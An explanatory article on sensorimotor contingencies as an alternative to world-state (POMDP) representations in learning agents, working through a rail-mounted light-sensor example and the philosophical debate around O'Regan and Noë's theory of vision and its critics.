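# Sensorimotor contingencies as an alternative to world-state representations in learning agents

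## Two ways for an agent to know its surroundings

A learning agent is a program or robot that acts, receives sensory readings, and changes how it acts based on the results. Designers usually build one around a description of the world. The agent infers the state of the world from its readings, then picks an action that suits that state. The sensorimotor approach starts instead with sensorimotor contingencies, which are regular relations between an agent's movements and the sensory changes that follow. When you turn your head left, for instance, everything you see shifts right. Such an agent starts without any description of the world and learns how its movements change its readings. The psychologist Kevin O'Regan and the philosopher Alva Noë based a theory of vision on these relations in 2001, and roboticists have since tried to turn the idea into working programs.

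Rafiee and Sutton (2026) find in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* that mainstream AI still mostly treats perception as a step before action.

### A hidden state and a belief about it

The standard formal version of the world-state design is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It came out of operations research, and Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, set it out for artificial intelligence. Their motivating case is a robot in a large office building. The robot sometimes overshoots when it turns, and a T-junction sometimes looks to it like an L-junction. Even with a map in memory, it has to work out where on the map it is. A POMDP has six parts:

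- a set of states $w$ that the world can be in;
- a set of actions $a$;
- a transition function $T(w,a,w')$, the probability that action $a$ takes the world from $w$ to $w'$;
- a reward function $R(w,a)$, the payoff the agent can expect at once from action $a$ in state $w$;
- a set of observations $o$;
- an observation function $O(w',a,o)$, the probability of observing $o$ when action $a$ has led to state $w'$.

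"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action. "Partially observable" means that the agent receives $o$ but never $w$. The definition does not specify how to describe a state. For the office robot, the natural choice is a world state, which is a description of the environment, including the agent's place in it, that does not depend on any agent's point of view.

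Kaelbling and colleagues divide the agent into a state estimator and a policy. The estimator maintains a belief state, which is a probability for every state $w$, and the policy maps that belief state to an action. After action $a$ and observation $o$, the estimator replaces the old belief $B$ with a new one:

$$B'(w') = \frac{O(w',a,o)\,\sum_{w} T(w,a,w')\,B(w)}{\Pr(o \mid a, B)}$$

The sum uses the old belief to calculate how probable each state is after the action. The observation function then weights each of these probabilities by how likely the agent's observation is in that state, and the denominator rescales the results so that they add up to one.

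They illustrate the update with a corridor of four squares, numbered from west to east. The goal is on square 3, and the other three squares look identical. The agent can go east or west. It moves in the intended direction with probability 0.9 and in the opposite direction otherwise, staying put if it runs into the end of the corridor. At the start it is equally likely to be on square 1, 2 or 4, so its belief is (0.333, 0.333, 0, 0.333). It goes east and does not see the goal. The move alone would give probabilities of 0.067, 0.300, 0.333 and 0.300. Not seeing the goal rules out square 3, and dividing the remaining probabilities by their total, 0.667, gives (0.100, 0.450, 0, 0.450). After a second move east, again without seeing the goal, the belief is (0.100, 0.164, 0, 0.736), so the agent is probably on square 4 and has good reason to go west.

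If the estimator computes correctly, the belief state contains everything in the agent's history that is relevant to the present state. It also gives the agent a reason to act to gain information. Kaelbling and colleagues don't distinguish actions that change the world from actions that gather information, because in general every action does both. For example, a robot that drives into a wall also learns something about its location.

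The drawback of this method is that it assumes the agent has a complete and correct model of the world's dynamics from the start. In the corridor, the agent already knows that there are four squares in a row and that the goal is on the third.

### An agent on a rail

Now take an agent that nobody has told anything of the kind. It sits on a straight rail with its base at position $b$. An arm extends from the base by a length $m$ and carries one light sensor at its tip. A lamp stands at $x$. The sensor is therefore at $b + m$, and its reading depends only on where the lamp is relative to it:

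$$s = f(x - b - m)$$

The agent receives $m$ and $s$ but never $x$ or $b$, and it does not have the formula. The scene is a simpler variant of one in *Space as an invention of biological organisms* (Terekhov and O'Regan, 2013), where a light sensor moves around inside a tray-shaped body beneath scattered lights.

To have some numbers, let $f(d) = 100/(1+d^2)$. The reading is then 100 right at the lamp, 50 at one unit's distance on either side, 20 at two units and 10 at three. Four arrangements of base and lamp give these readings:

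| Base $b$ | Lamp $x$ | $m=0$ | $m=1$ | $m=2$ | $m=3$ | $m=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| 9 | 12 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| 4 | 6 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 50 | 20 |
| 5 | 7 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 50 | 20 |

A world-state model of the scene contains the positions of the base and the lamp ($b$ and $x$), the length of the arm ($m$), the function $f$, and rules for how each command changes $b$ or $m$. If $b = 4$ and $x = 7$, the agent can infer that extending the arm to 3 will bring the reading to 100. If the agent is unsure of $b$ and $x$, it can hold a belief over pairs of positions and update it as in the corridor.

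A sensorimotor model of the same scene contains only the five readings in the top row, each paired with an arm length. At $m=1$ the reading is 20. Extending the arm to 3 raises it to 100, and extending it further to 4 lowers it to 50. The model doesn't represent the lamp or the rail, but it predicts how moving the arm will change the light reading just as well as the world-state model does.

Terekhov and O'Regan go further and argue that their agent does not need the notion of space as long as the scene stays still, because the relation between its muscle signal and its light reading accounts for its whole world. This relation need not preserve physical distances. An unknown function links the muscle signal to the sensor's real position, so a plot of light against muscle signal is a stretched and squeezed copy of the true light profile. The distortion does not harm the agent, which has no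 other profile to compare with this copy.

A naive agent receives raw motor and sensory values and has no information about its body, its sensors or space. *Grounding Perception* (Laflaquière, Hemion and colleagues, 2018) describes this situation in general form as $S = \phi_E(M)$, where $M$ is the motor state, $S$ the sensory state, $E$ the unknown state of the environment and $\phi$ an unknown law. The agent can sort its inputs by how its own movements transform them. If its sensor faces a straight line, sliding the sensor along the line leaves the input unchanged, whereas for a circle the movement that does this is a rotation about the circle's centre. The agent can use that difference to tell a line from a circle without any prior idea of shape.

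The two designs also differ in what they treat as an input. For the office robot, an observation is evidence about a state. *Inverting the Interaction Cycle to Model Embodied Agents* proposes starting the cycle with the agent, which sends out an experiment and receives the result as input. *Artificial Interactionism* (2022) calls the opposing view "isolated perception", which covers any design where the processing that produces percepts runs independently of the processing that selects actions. A design can be isolated however much processing it does. David Marr's account of vision, for example, goes through several stages from grey levels to three-dimensional shapes and still counts as isolated. The POMDP fits this definition less clearly, because its update formula includes the action, and Rafiee and Sutton themselves list it among the frameworks that capture part of the coupling between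 action and perception.

A single table of readings fails as soon as the lamp moves. If the lamp moves from 7 to 6, an agent that expects 20 at $m=1$ gets 50. *Discovering Latent States for Model Learning* (2016) argues that an agent needs no memory or internal state if its readings depend only on its own actions, but if a hidden cause also affects the readings, the agent can improve its predictions only by keeping an internal estimate of that cause. On the rail, the agent would need a set of tables and a record of which one currently applies. That record functions much like a belief about a hidden state, but it tracks only $x - b$, the one quantity that distinguishes the tables, rather than $x$ and $b$ separately.

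### Frames of reference, and situations that look the same

The positions 4 and 7 belong to an allocentric description, which locates things in a frame fixed to the environment (here, the rail). An egocentric, or agent-centred, description locates them relative to the agent's body or actions. With the base at 4, the lamp at 7 and the arm extended by 1, the lamp is 3 units ahead of the base and 2 units ahead of the sensor. In terms of action, extending the arm by 2 more units will bring the most light. Extending the arm changes the lamp's distance from the sensor but not from the base, and rolling the base along changes both distances, but neither movement changes $x$.

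Pose is the position and orientation of an agent's body or sensor. The agent can't turn on the rail, so the pose of its base is just $b$ and that of its sensor is $b + m$. The pose of a robot on a floor consists of two coordinates and a heading. Motor state is the current configuration of the agent's own motors or joints, which the agent can read, and here it is $m$. Pose and motor state are easy to confuse because both sound like knowing where one's body is, but the agent can know to the millimetre how far its arm is extended without knowing where it is on the rail.

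In the top two rows of the table, a base at 4 with a lamp at 7 gives the same reading at every arm length as a base at 9 with a lamp at 12. This is an example of perceptual aliasing, in which different situations produce the same observation. Whitehead and Ballard introduced the term in *Learning to Perceive and Act by Trial and Error* (1991) and defined it more broadly, as a many-to-many mapping between world states and internal states. Their definition also covers one world state that produces several internal states, depending on where the agent directs its attention.

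The agent can resolve some aliasing by moving its arm. A reading of 50 at $m=2$ could mean that the lamp is one unit ahead of the sensor or one unit behind it. If the agent extends the arm to $m=3$, the reading changes to 100 in the first case and 20 in the second. But no arm movement can distinguish the top two rows.

Whether confusing the top two rows matters depends on the task. *Reinforcement Learning with Perceptual Aliasing* uses "perceptual aliasing" only for situations that look alike but require different responses, such as those of a robot that sees only forward and should back up only if there is a battery charger behind it. The rail agent can confuse the two rows without harm if it only has to bring its sensor to the lamp, but it needs $b$ if it has to get back to a charging socket at position 0.

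When the difference between two states matters, confusing them can also lead an agent to choose badly in other states. Whitehead and Ballard took a row of eight states with a reward of 5,000 at the right end, so that the best policy is always to go right, and gave the learner an internal representation in which the third and sixth states look the same. The learner used Q-learning, a method that estimates from experience how much future reward each action in each state will bring. It learned a single value for the merged state, between the two true values and therefore too high for the third state. From the fourth state, going left then looked better than going right. Even a learner that began with the optimal policy drifted away from it and never settled on another.

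### Three claims that are easy to run together

Supporters of the sensorimotor approach often make three separate claims together: that perception depends on action, that an agent should describe things relative to itself, and that it needs no internal model of the world. Evidence for one of these claims is not necessarily evidence for the others.

Nobody disputes that perception depends on action in a weak sense. Moving the arm changes the sensor reading, and a POMDP agent will move its arm for that reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action-based Theories of Perception* calls this dependence instrumental, because action is a means of changing the input and perception depends directly on the input alone. Action-based theorists hold that perception can also depend on action constitutively, meaning that action, or the capacity for it, is part of what perceiving is. The rail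 example cannot settle which view is correct. A table of how the arm affects the light is equally useful on both, so an engineer can use the method without choosing between them.

Describing things relative to the agent is a choice of coordinates. A designer could make $x - b$ the hidden state of a POMDP and update a belief over it with the same formula as before. Neuroscience offers some support for agent-centred coordinates. Pak (2023), in *Sensorimotor Contingencies*, describes visual neurons that respond to positions relative to a limb, and macaque neurons whose receptive fields moved with a tool the animal was using. Pak uses such findings, together with behavioural experiments, to question whether animals have passive internal representations at all. The neurons seem to support a more modest conclusion, because a cell that responds to places near the hand still registers a place in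 hand-centred coordinates.

The strongest claim is that an agent needs no internal model, and for some tasks this is plainly true. The rail agent can find a lamp within reach by extending its arm while the reading rises and reversing when it falls, which requires one remembered reading and no table. Rafiee and Sutton quote the roboticist Rodney Brooks's line that "the world is its own best model", on the ground that no internal model can capture the world's full variety. This is a good reason to keep looking but a weaker reason to do without a model, because an incomplete model can still be useful. With the five-entry table, the agent can predict the reading at $m=0$ immediately, whereas with only the light-seeking rule it must move its arm there to find out. Not everyone in the sensorimotor camp would agree that the light-seeking agent perceives, either. On the definition that Laflaquière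 and colleagues use, an agent perceives only when the predicted outcomes of its actions guide its choice, and otherwise it merely reacts. Prediction requires some sort of model, so on their account the dependence of perception on action is a reason to have one.

Their own program builds an internal model. In one simulation, a sensor on a single motor measures its distance to a wall that can stand in 15 positions. From random movements alone, the program sorted its sensorimotor states into groups, each of which matched one position of the wall. *Interacting with Other Agents Without a-priori Knowledge* (Gay, Suro and Jamont, 2025) starts with an agent that has no notion of space and whose only input is feedback from the interactions it attempts. The agent builds an egocentric memory of affordances (actions that a situation makes possible) and keeps track of them as it moves, even once it can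 no longer detect them. Both programs learn from the consequences of movement, and their internal models describe things relative to the agent rather than mapping them in a frame fixed to the environment.

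## The philosophical case that perceiving is a skill of acting

It is widely accepted that we see more by moving our eyes and heads. In *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness*, O'Regan and Noë (2001) made the stronger claim that seeing is itself a way of acting. They wanted to explain what it is like to see, which an engineer can ignore, but their argument also involves the problem of what a naive agent can learn from unlabeled signals.

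### What an inner picture leaves out

On the usual account, the brain uses the light reaching the eye to build an internal representation of the scene, and we see when that representation becomes active. O'Regan and Noë accept that the brain contains maps of the visual field, with cells laid out to match the retina, but they deny that these maps explain seeing. Calling a map a picture doesn't help, because there is nobody inside the head to look at it. Even if researchers found that visual awareness always came with brain cells oscillating in step, 40 to 70 times a second, they would still have to explain why this rhythm produces experience when oscillations elsewhere in nature don't.

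The differences between the senses raise the same problem. In 1838 the physiologist Johannes Müller proposed that a sensation is visual because it travels along the nerves that come from the eye. O'Regan and Noë object that the nerve carrying a signal can't explain why the signal feels like light rather than sound. They look instead at how the signal changes when the perceiver moves.

### A vessel with scrambled cables

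O'Regan and Noë imagine engineers steering an underwater vessel around the wreck of the Titanic by remote control. A sea monster has mixed up the connections in the control cable, so the screens and dials show nonsense and the levers no longer do what they used to. The engineers can still recover by pressing buttons, watching how the readings change, and working out which controls drive the vessel and which lights belong to which sensors. O'Regan and Noë argue that the brain is in a similar position, because nothing about a nerve signal itself marks it as coming from the eye rather than the skin. On their view, the difference has to lie in how the signal changes when the body moves.

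The comparison makes the brain's task look easier than it is. The engineers already know that their vessel has cameras and arms, so they only have to work out which controls go with which parts. A naive agent would also have to discover what parts it has.

O'Regan and Noë sort the contingencies into two groups, the first of which depends on the sense organ. The image on the retina shifts and distorts when the eyes turn, expands when the body moves forward, and disappears during a blink. Blinking doesn't affect a sound, but turning the head changes the delay between its arrival at each ear, and moving towards the source makes it louder. These contingencies hold whatever the perceiver is looking at or listening to, and they make vision visual and hearing auditory.

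Other contingencies depend on the object. As a pitcher turns, its handle disappears behind the body and then reappears, which never happens with a bottle. A coin's outline narrows as the coin tilts, and one patient who gained sight after being blind from birth was astonished that a round thing could change its shape so much. For O'Regan and Noë, the visual quality of a shape is the set of all the distortions it would undergo if it moved or we did. This set is infinite, so the brain can't store it, but it can extract the laws that the set obeys.

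On O'Regan and Noë's account, a perceiver sees by exploring in a way that sensorimotor contingencies govern, and must have "mastery" of those contingencies, meaning practical know-how that few perceivers could put into words. They compare this to a missile tracking an aircraft, whose guidance system has to allow for the target's image shifting right when the missile turns left. To be aware of a feature, a perceiver must also use it in thought, speech or planning. A driver deep in conversation, for example, can adjust to the car ahead without noticing that it is red. O'Regan and Noë allow that a machine could meet this condition for awareness too.

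### A straight line under any wiring

The most precise part of the argument concerns a straight line, assumed to be infinitely long. If the eye moves off the line, the stimulation changes, but if it moves along the line, every receptor that was on the line's image is still on it afterwards, so the stimulation stays the same.

Suppose a toy retina has nine receptors in three rows, and the image of a line falls on the middle row. Receptors 4, 5 and 6 fire, and scrambled wiring delivers their signals to terminals 2, 9 and 7 in the brain. When the eye moves along the line, the same three terminals stay active. When it moves upwards, the image lands on another row and three different terminals become active, say 1, 4 and 8. The active terminals look nothing like a line in either case, but only moving along the line leaves them unchanged. In general, if $r$ is the pattern on the retina and $C$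 is the wiring, the brain receives $C(r)$. A movement that leaves $r$ unchanged also leaves $C(r)$ unchanged, as long as $C$ stays fixed during the movement.

This proves that some facts about shape are preserved under any fixed scrambling of the signal, so an agent can detect them without knowing how its sensor is built. It also removes one reason to think the brain must first correct the distorted image. The line and circle examples in *Grounding Perception* depend on the same property.

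An unchanged signal does not prove that the eye is looking at a straight line. A blank wall or a dead optic nerve also leaves the signal unchanged, whichever way the eye moves. An eye that can only rotate can't distinguish a straight line from a hoop that circles the head at eye level, because both project onto the same arc of the retina. The perceiver would have to raise or lower its head to tell them apart. The geometry also doesn't show that brains code shape in this way. O'Regan and Noë call that idea essential to their theory but admit that it had not been developed much in the literature. The agent still needs some memory, because it has to retain the earlier signal to notice that nothing has changed.

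### The world as an outside memory

If a perceiver can get any detail by looking, the brain has less need to store a copy of the scene. O'Regan and Noë therefore describe the world as an outside memory that the perceiver consults by looking. We feel that we see everything at once because each thing we check is visible, much as a refrigerator light seems always to be on because it is on whenever we open the door.

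They support this with experiments on change blindness. Observers watch a photograph in which a large object repeatedly moves, changes colour or vanishes, while a brief flicker over the whole picture masks each change. Many observers have great difficulty finding what changed. In a flight simulator, two of eight experienced pilots landed through an aircraft that was in plain view on the runway. The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search the same unchanging display up to 350 times for different targets, and the searches became no more efficient.

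In *Putting the Brakes on Enactive Perception* (2006), the philosopher Jesse Prinz suggests another explanation, that the visual system may store both versions of a scene in detail but fail to compare them. In one study, people didn't notice that a basketball had become a volleyball, but when they had to guess which ball they had seen first, they were right, so they had evidently stored more than they noticed. Wolfe's result is harder to explain this way, but it is complicated by the finding that people who memorised the display and searched it from memory were faster than those who had it in front of them. So people could form a usable internal record, but they looked instead when the display was in view.

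In *Précis of Action in Perception*, Noë (2006) compares two ways of reaching a castle on a hill in a strange city. One visitor plots a route on a map, while another keeps the castle in sight and walks towards it. The second method takes less work, but Noë grants that it fails at night or in a maze of dead ends. Looking can replace a map only where the target is in view and the way to it is fairly direct.

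### The plate that looks elliptical

The *Précis* summarises Noë's 2004 book *Action in Perception*, which adds an account of how we see the shapes of solid things. Seen from an angle, a round plate also looks elliptical in some sense. Noë calls the ellipse the plate's perspectival shape, meaning the shape of the patch that would just cover the plate on a plane perpendicular to the line of sight. A 24-centimetre plate tilted by 60 degrees, seen from far enough away, has a perspectival shape of about 24 by 12 centimetres. As the viewer moves round to face the plate, the ellipse widens into a circle. In Noë's account, the viewer sees that the plate is round by seeing the ellipse and understanding how it would change with movement.

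Briscoe (2008), in *Vision, Action, and Make-Perceive*, rejects both steps. He argues that a tilted plate looks round with one edge farther away, not elliptical, because the light carries information about depth, such as shading, texture and the difference between the two eyes' images. To notice the ellipse, we have to imagine a flat outline laid over what we see. The second step, in his view, confuses seeing a shape with recognising an object from any side. We can see the surfaces of an unfamiliar rock without knowing how it looks from behind, and some patients with brain damage perceive depth normally but can't recognise objects. Recognition from stored views would also require a very large number of views for some objects. By one count, a globe has one distinct view, a cube has 26, and a sculpture by Giambologna has more than 100,000.

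Briscoe also finds that Noë switches between two accounts of what changes with movement: the perspectival shape, which belongs to the visible world, and the stimulation of the nerves, which nobody sees. A learning agent starts with the stimulation. The straight-line argument also concerns stimulation, so Briscoe's objections to perspectival shape do not affect it. Prinz objects more broadly that a viewer who sits still can learn how a plate's appearance changes by watching someone else turn it, so knowledge of the changes need not be knowledge about one's own movements.

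### The kitten in the gondola

The best-known developmental evidence is an experiment that Richard Held and Alan Hein published in 1963. They raised kittens in darkness except for a couple of hours a day and harnessed them in pairs to a carousel. One kitten walked and pulled the other round in a gondola, so both received the same visual stimulation but only the walking kitten produced it by its own movement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Held and Hein reported that only the walking kittens avoided an apparent drop, blinked at looming objects, and put out their paws under visual guidance. Noë's explanation is that a kitten can test how movement affects what it sees only by moving itself.

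Prinz replies that the passive kitten could see. After its release it walked about and responded to objects, though clumsily. It may have ignored the drop because it had never learned what an edge means for an animal on foot, and misplaced its paws because it had never practised aiming them. This explanation is plausible for the paws and the drop, but it fits the failure to blink less well, because a kitten can shut its eyes without ever having walked. The Encyclopedia adds that riding in the gondola may have disrupted an inborn paw-placing response. Prinz also says that nobody had replicated the study and that the passive kittens recovered quickly.

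The evidence from children is mixed. Prinz cites a 2002 study of infants whose muscle atrophy had kept them from moving, which found no loss in their visual understanding of space. *Perception as self-organizing interaction* (Leisman, Roy and Alfasi, 2026), a theoretical paper, cites other work in which restricted movement delayed or altered the development of depth perception. Both findings could be correct if moving is the usual way to calibrate vision but not the only one. Self-movement would then be valuable to a learner but not part of what seeing is.

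### Prisms and inverting lenses

Adults can relearn the link between movement and vision. In the nineteenth century, Hermann von Helmholtz practised reaching while wearing prisms that shifted everything 16 to 18 degrees to the left. At first he reached too far left, but his aim recovered with practice, and when he took the prisms off he missed to the right.

Held and his colleagues tested whether the wearer has to make the movements to adapt. In one condition, people swung a visible hand back and forth along an arc in time with a metronome. In the other, an experimenter moved the hand along the same arc at the same rate. The hand looked the same in both conditions, but Held reported adaptation only in people who moved it themselves. He concluded that they had relearned how their own motor commands change what they see.

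Later experiments found that people also adapted when someone else moved their limbs, and in some studies when they didn't move at all. The Encyclopedia favours the explanation that people adapt when they get clear information that vision and the felt position of the body disagree. We sense the position of a limb much more accurately when we move it ourselves, so active movement makes the disagreement more obvious. This explanation accounts for Held's result and also for the later ones, which his own theory does not explain.

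People can adapt to lenses that invert or reverse the whole scene, which raises the question of what changes when they do. For 81.5 hours over eight days, George Stratton wore a device that turned the image in one eye upside down. His movements were laborious at first, but by the end he could do many things fluently, and the scene often seemed to him the right way up. Noë says that wearers first go through a partial "experiential blindness", in which their eyes receive sharp images but they can't make normal sense of them. One wearer of prism spectacles reported walls that slanted down to the road and trucks that bent. Noë then describes three stages of adaptation to left-right reversal. Things on the left first look as if they are on the right, then also sound and feel as if they are there, and finally look as if they are on the left again.

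Prinz denies that this is blindness. Wearers see well enough to notice that they have thrown something in the wrong direction and to correct the next throw. The distortions appear when they move, and he attributes them to mistaken visual expectations. He also doubts that vision itself flips in the final stage. On the proprioceptive account of adaptation, which Stratton's own reports helped to inspire, the scene stays reversed and the felt position of the body shifts to match it. Similarly, people can learn to comb their hair in a mirror without the reflection ever seeming to move onto their head. When Stratton took his lenses off, the room looked bewildering, but he hardly felt that it was upside down, as he should have if his vision had flipped. Prinz adds that studies of prism adaptation found the crucial changes in the cerebellum and parietal cortex, which deal with the body, and not in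 visual cortex.

Noë and the philosopher Susan Hurley answer that the proprioceptive account implies that people are wrong about their own experience, since things would still look reversed to them while seeming normal. The Encyclopedia replies that a reversed scene can come to seem normal just because the wearer has learned to cope with it easily, as people learn to read mirror writing.

After 18 days in reversing spectacles, a man named Grill saw traffic on the correct side of the road but still saw the number plates in mirror writing. O'Regan and Noë take this as evidence against an inner picture, which should flip all at once or not at all. They suggest that reading and reaching adapt separately. But the proprioceptive account can explain it too, if Grill's sense of left and right had shifted while the look of the letters had not. The case shows that adaptation is piecemeal, but not which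 part of the system adapts.

### Seeing through the skin

In the late 1960s and 1970s, Paul Bach-y-Rita developed a device that turned the picture from a television camera into a pattern of vibrations on the skin. One version had 400 vibrators on the user's back. Blind users mostly failed to identify objects while the camera stood still. Once they could move the camera themselves, they succeeded, and they came to perceive the objects as in front of them rather than on their skin. When someone else worked the zoom without warning, one trained user threw his head back and raised his arms in front of him, although the vibrations were on his back.

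The need to control the camera is weaker evidence than O'Regan and Noë suggest when they call it an "empirical verification of the mainstay" of their theory. The Encyclopedia points out that users who don't control the camera usually don't know how it is moving either, so they can't tell whether a change on the skin comes from the camera or from the scene. They may lack information rather than skill. An experiment could separate these two explanations by moving the camera for users while reporting each movement to them through another channel. If they learned to perceive objects, control would matter only as a source of information.

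Charles Lenay reduced the device to one light sensor on a fingertip, which sounds a beep or triggers a vibration whenever it points at a light. Users soon stop noticing the signal and feel that something is there in front of them, even at moments when the device is silent. A single on-off signal contains no distance, but the movements that keep it on do. O'Regan and Noë give the geometry for a sensor on a jointed arm. Let $\alpha$ be the angle between upper arm and torso, $\beta$ the angle between forearm and upper arm, and $L$ the distance to the light, with the upper arm as the unit of length. The sensor stays on the light as long as

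$$L = \sin\alpha - \cos\alpha\,\tan(\alpha+\beta)$$

As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 30 degrees, $\beta$ has to change by 15 degrees if the light is one unit away and by about 27 degrees if it is two units away. The user only needs to learn which combinations of joint positions keep the signal on, not the formula.

Lenay and Sylvain Hanneton also tested a version for shapes, described in *Action-Oriented Representation* (Mandik, 2005). Participants moved a pen over a tablet, which moved a cursor across a figure they couldn't see. A stimulator on one fingertip switched on whenever the cursor was on the figure. People who controlled the pen could identify simple lines and curves, but people who only received the touches could not. This is to be expected, because a sequence of touches doesn't specify a shape unless the receiver knows where the pen was each time. The experiment shows that movement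 can supply spatial information that the sensor alone lacks, but not that the resulting perception consists of movement.

Researchers also disagree about whether users of the camera device see at all. O'Regan and Noë say that they do, in a limited way, because the contingencies resemble those of vision. For example, objects block one another from view and look larger as the camera approaches. Prinz thinks the experience is still touch. We feel the road through the wheels of a car without seeing it, and someone who learns that an alarm means smoke doesn't smell smoke when it sounds. Noë claims only that the experience is like vision to the extent that the contingencies match.

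### Seeing without the use of movement

Some effects of brain damage seem to challenge the idea that seeing is a bodily skill, which implies that damage to the control of movement should also damage sight. David Milner and Melvyn Goodale argue that the brain has two largely separate visual systems, a ventral stream for conscious perception and a dorsal stream for guiding action. Their patient D.F. couldn't judge the width of a block by eye, yet opened her fingers to the right width when she reached for it. Conversely, patients with optic ataxia can report where an object is and how it is oriented, but they reach for it wrongly.

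Noë answers that, according to the theory, seeing depends on understanding how movement changes stimulation, and a patient who can't reach for a cup may still understand that. He says the theory never included the claim that seeing is for guiding action. The Encyclopedia accepts this reply. Prinz does not, because the brain areas known to relate visual information to movement belong to the dorsal stream, which works outside awareness. He says that if the knowledge behind conscious sight is somewhere else, Noë has to show where, and that there is no evidence for it in the ventral stream.

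Prinz also objects that people with spinal injuries, paralysed eye muscles or wasted motor cortex can still see. Noë replies that paralysed people keep their practical understanding of what movement would do, and that most can still move their eyes. He adds that an image held perfectly still on the retina fades from view, so an eye that never moved would go blind. But the image is visible before it fades, and Prinz compares the dependence to that of a lamp with a motion detector, which needs movement to turn on even though its light is not made of movement.

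The lamp also counts against a more recent statement of the case. Leisman and colleagues write that disrupting normal movement alters experience even when the stimulus stays the same, and conclude that action plays a constitutive role in perception. But the finding would be the same if movement were only a cause of perception. The experiments with kittens, prisms and tactile devices vary who controls the movement, or how movement changes the input, and then test for effects on what the perceiver can do. Such experiments can show that movement is a cause of perception, but they aren't designed to show whether it is also a component.

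### Does knowing the contingencies count as representing them?

The philosopher Ned Block accused O'Regan and Noë of behaviourism, because they seem to reduce experience to patterns of input and output. Noë replies with the example of the sound "nein", which a German speaker hears as "no" and an English speaker may hear as "nine", because they bring different knowledge to it. In the same way, he says, perceivers bring practical knowledge to their sensory stimulation. This answers Block by placing practical knowledge between input and output, which raises the question of what that knowledge is.

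Hutto (2005) argues in *Knowing what?* that the knowledge of sensorimotor contingencies in O'Regan and Noë's theory threatens to become the kind of internal representation the theory set out to avoid. O'Regan and Noë write that the brain would have to "assume" or "conclude" that it was hallucinating if certain changes in its input failed to occur, which sounds like reasoning from stored facts. They also say that seeing an object as stationary consists in knowing that its image would shift one way if the eye moved left and the other way if it moved right, which looks like knowledge of a fact. Hutto tries rewriting this knowledge as a skill, and gets the odd result that people can see only if they know how to move their eyes so as to shift images on their retinas. People can demonstrate and teach a skill like tying shoelaces, but nobody learns to see that way.

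Hutto proposes dropping the requirement that perceivers know the sensorimotor laws. A falling stone conforms to the law of gravity without having mastered it, and a perceiver's eyes and brain can conform to sensorimotor laws in the same sense. What an experience is like would then depend on how the body actually interacts with things, whether or not anything in the perceiver keeps track of it. Hutto admits that this makes the theory less exciting. In his version, "seeing is an activity of exploring the world" is close to an ordinary definition of "seeing".

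With only its light-seeking rule, the agent on the rail conforms to the contingencies without storing any, as Hutto would like. With its table of readings, it also has expectations about movements it isn't making, and these can be wrong if the lamp has moved. O'Regan and Noë need an agent with such expectations, because they explain our sense of a whole scene by our knowledge of what we would see if we looked. These expectations are stored and can be false, so they are representations in the ordinary sense of the word.

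Prinz raises the related problem that a rule of the form "this movement will bring that sensation" presupposes sensations, so it can't explain what they are. This is a serious problem for a theory of experience, but it doesn't affect a robot, because the robot's designer supplies the sensor values and asks only how they change.

Mandik takes a middle position, keeping representations but changing what they are about. On the standard view, a brain state represents a thing if its function is to be caused by that thing, which leaves out the perceiver's actions. Mandik imagines a creature that locates a lamp by comparing the readings from two light sensors. A creature with one sensor has to swing it from side to side and compare readings over time, so it needs to know which way the sensor was pointing for each one. It can feel the position of its muscles, or it can keep a copy of the command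 it sent them. In the second case, the lamp's perceived direction depends partly on an output, the motor command. Mandik uses the term "action-oriented representations" for states whose content includes commands for behaviour.

Noë's later position is close to this. The *Précis* allows that representations in the brain may even be necessary for perception, and rejects only the idea that vision consists in building a detailed internal model of the world. Leisman and colleagues likewise keep prediction, but treat it as a way of coordinating action rather than reconstructing hidden causes. The rail agent's table is also a representation on Mandik's terms. It doesn't give the lamp's position, but it specifies how far to extend the arm to get the most light.

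## Learning contingencies from sequences of actions and outcomes

The agent on the rail must learn its table of readings before it can use the table, and to program that learning, a designer must first decide what counts as a contingency. O'Regan and Noë define contingencies only as the structure of the rules by which motor actions change sensory input. Buhrmann, Di Paolo and Barandiaran (2013), in *A Dynamical Systems Account of Sensorimotor Contingencies*, argue that supporters of the theory use the term in four senses that need separate definitions.

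### From what the body allows to what the agent does

Buhrmann and colleagues treat the agent and its surroundings as one system of five coupled quantities. Angulo and Acevedo-Valle, in *On Dynamical Systems for Sensorimotor Contingencies. A First Approach from Control Engineering*, write out the equations, which in slightly different letters are:

$$\dot e = E(e,p),\qquad \dot s = S(e,a),\qquad \dot a = A(a,s),\qquad \dot m = M(a),\qquad \dot p = B(m,e)$$

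A dot over a variable marks its rate of change. The environment $e$ affects the sensors $s$, which affect the agent's internal state $a$ (its neural activity, for instance). The internal state drives the motor command $m$, which changes the body's configuration and position $p$. This changes how the environment affects the sensors.

The *sensorimotor environment* is the relation $s = g(m)$ that remains when we delete the equation for $\dot m$ and let the motor command vary independently of the agent's internal state. Its local slope is $\partial s/\partial m$. On the rail, with arm length as the motor variable, each row of the table is a sample of this relation. With the base at 4, the lamp at 7 and the arm extended by 1, the reading rises at a rate of 16 per unit of extension. Every agent with the same arm and sensor in the same place has the same sensorimotor environment, regardless of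 how it acts.

The *sensorimotor habitat* includes the missing equation. It is the set of all paths that a particular agent follows through its sensorimotor environment from a range of starting points. Suppose the rail agent follows its light-seeking rule in steps of one unit. It extends its arm from 0 to 4, finds that the reading has dropped from 100 to 50, and reverses. From then on, the arm swings between 2 and 4, passing the lamp each time. An agent that always keeps its arm at 1 has the same sensorimotor environment but a different habitat.

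A pattern in the habitat is a *sensorimotor coordination* if it occurs reliably and helps the agent to do something. To tell a soft sponge from a hard one, a person can squeeze to a set pressure and notice how far the fingers moved, or squeeze by a set distance and notice the pressure. Both patterns are coordinations for this task, but stroking the sponge lightly is not. A broken guidance system may steer a missile along a stable path, but this isn't a coordination if the missile doesn't track aircraft. A *sensorimotor strategy* is an organisation of coordinations that the agent uses because it works better by some standard, such as the speed or accuracy that a worker sorting thousands of sponges a day would need.

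Most examples in the literature illustrate only the sensorimotor environment: they describe how a movement would change sensory input, but not why the perceiver makes that movement. Buhrmann and colleagues ask, for example, why we don't stroke a sponge and squeeze a table. A theory that treats perception as skilled action has to explain such choices, and a program that selects its own movements needs a way to make them.

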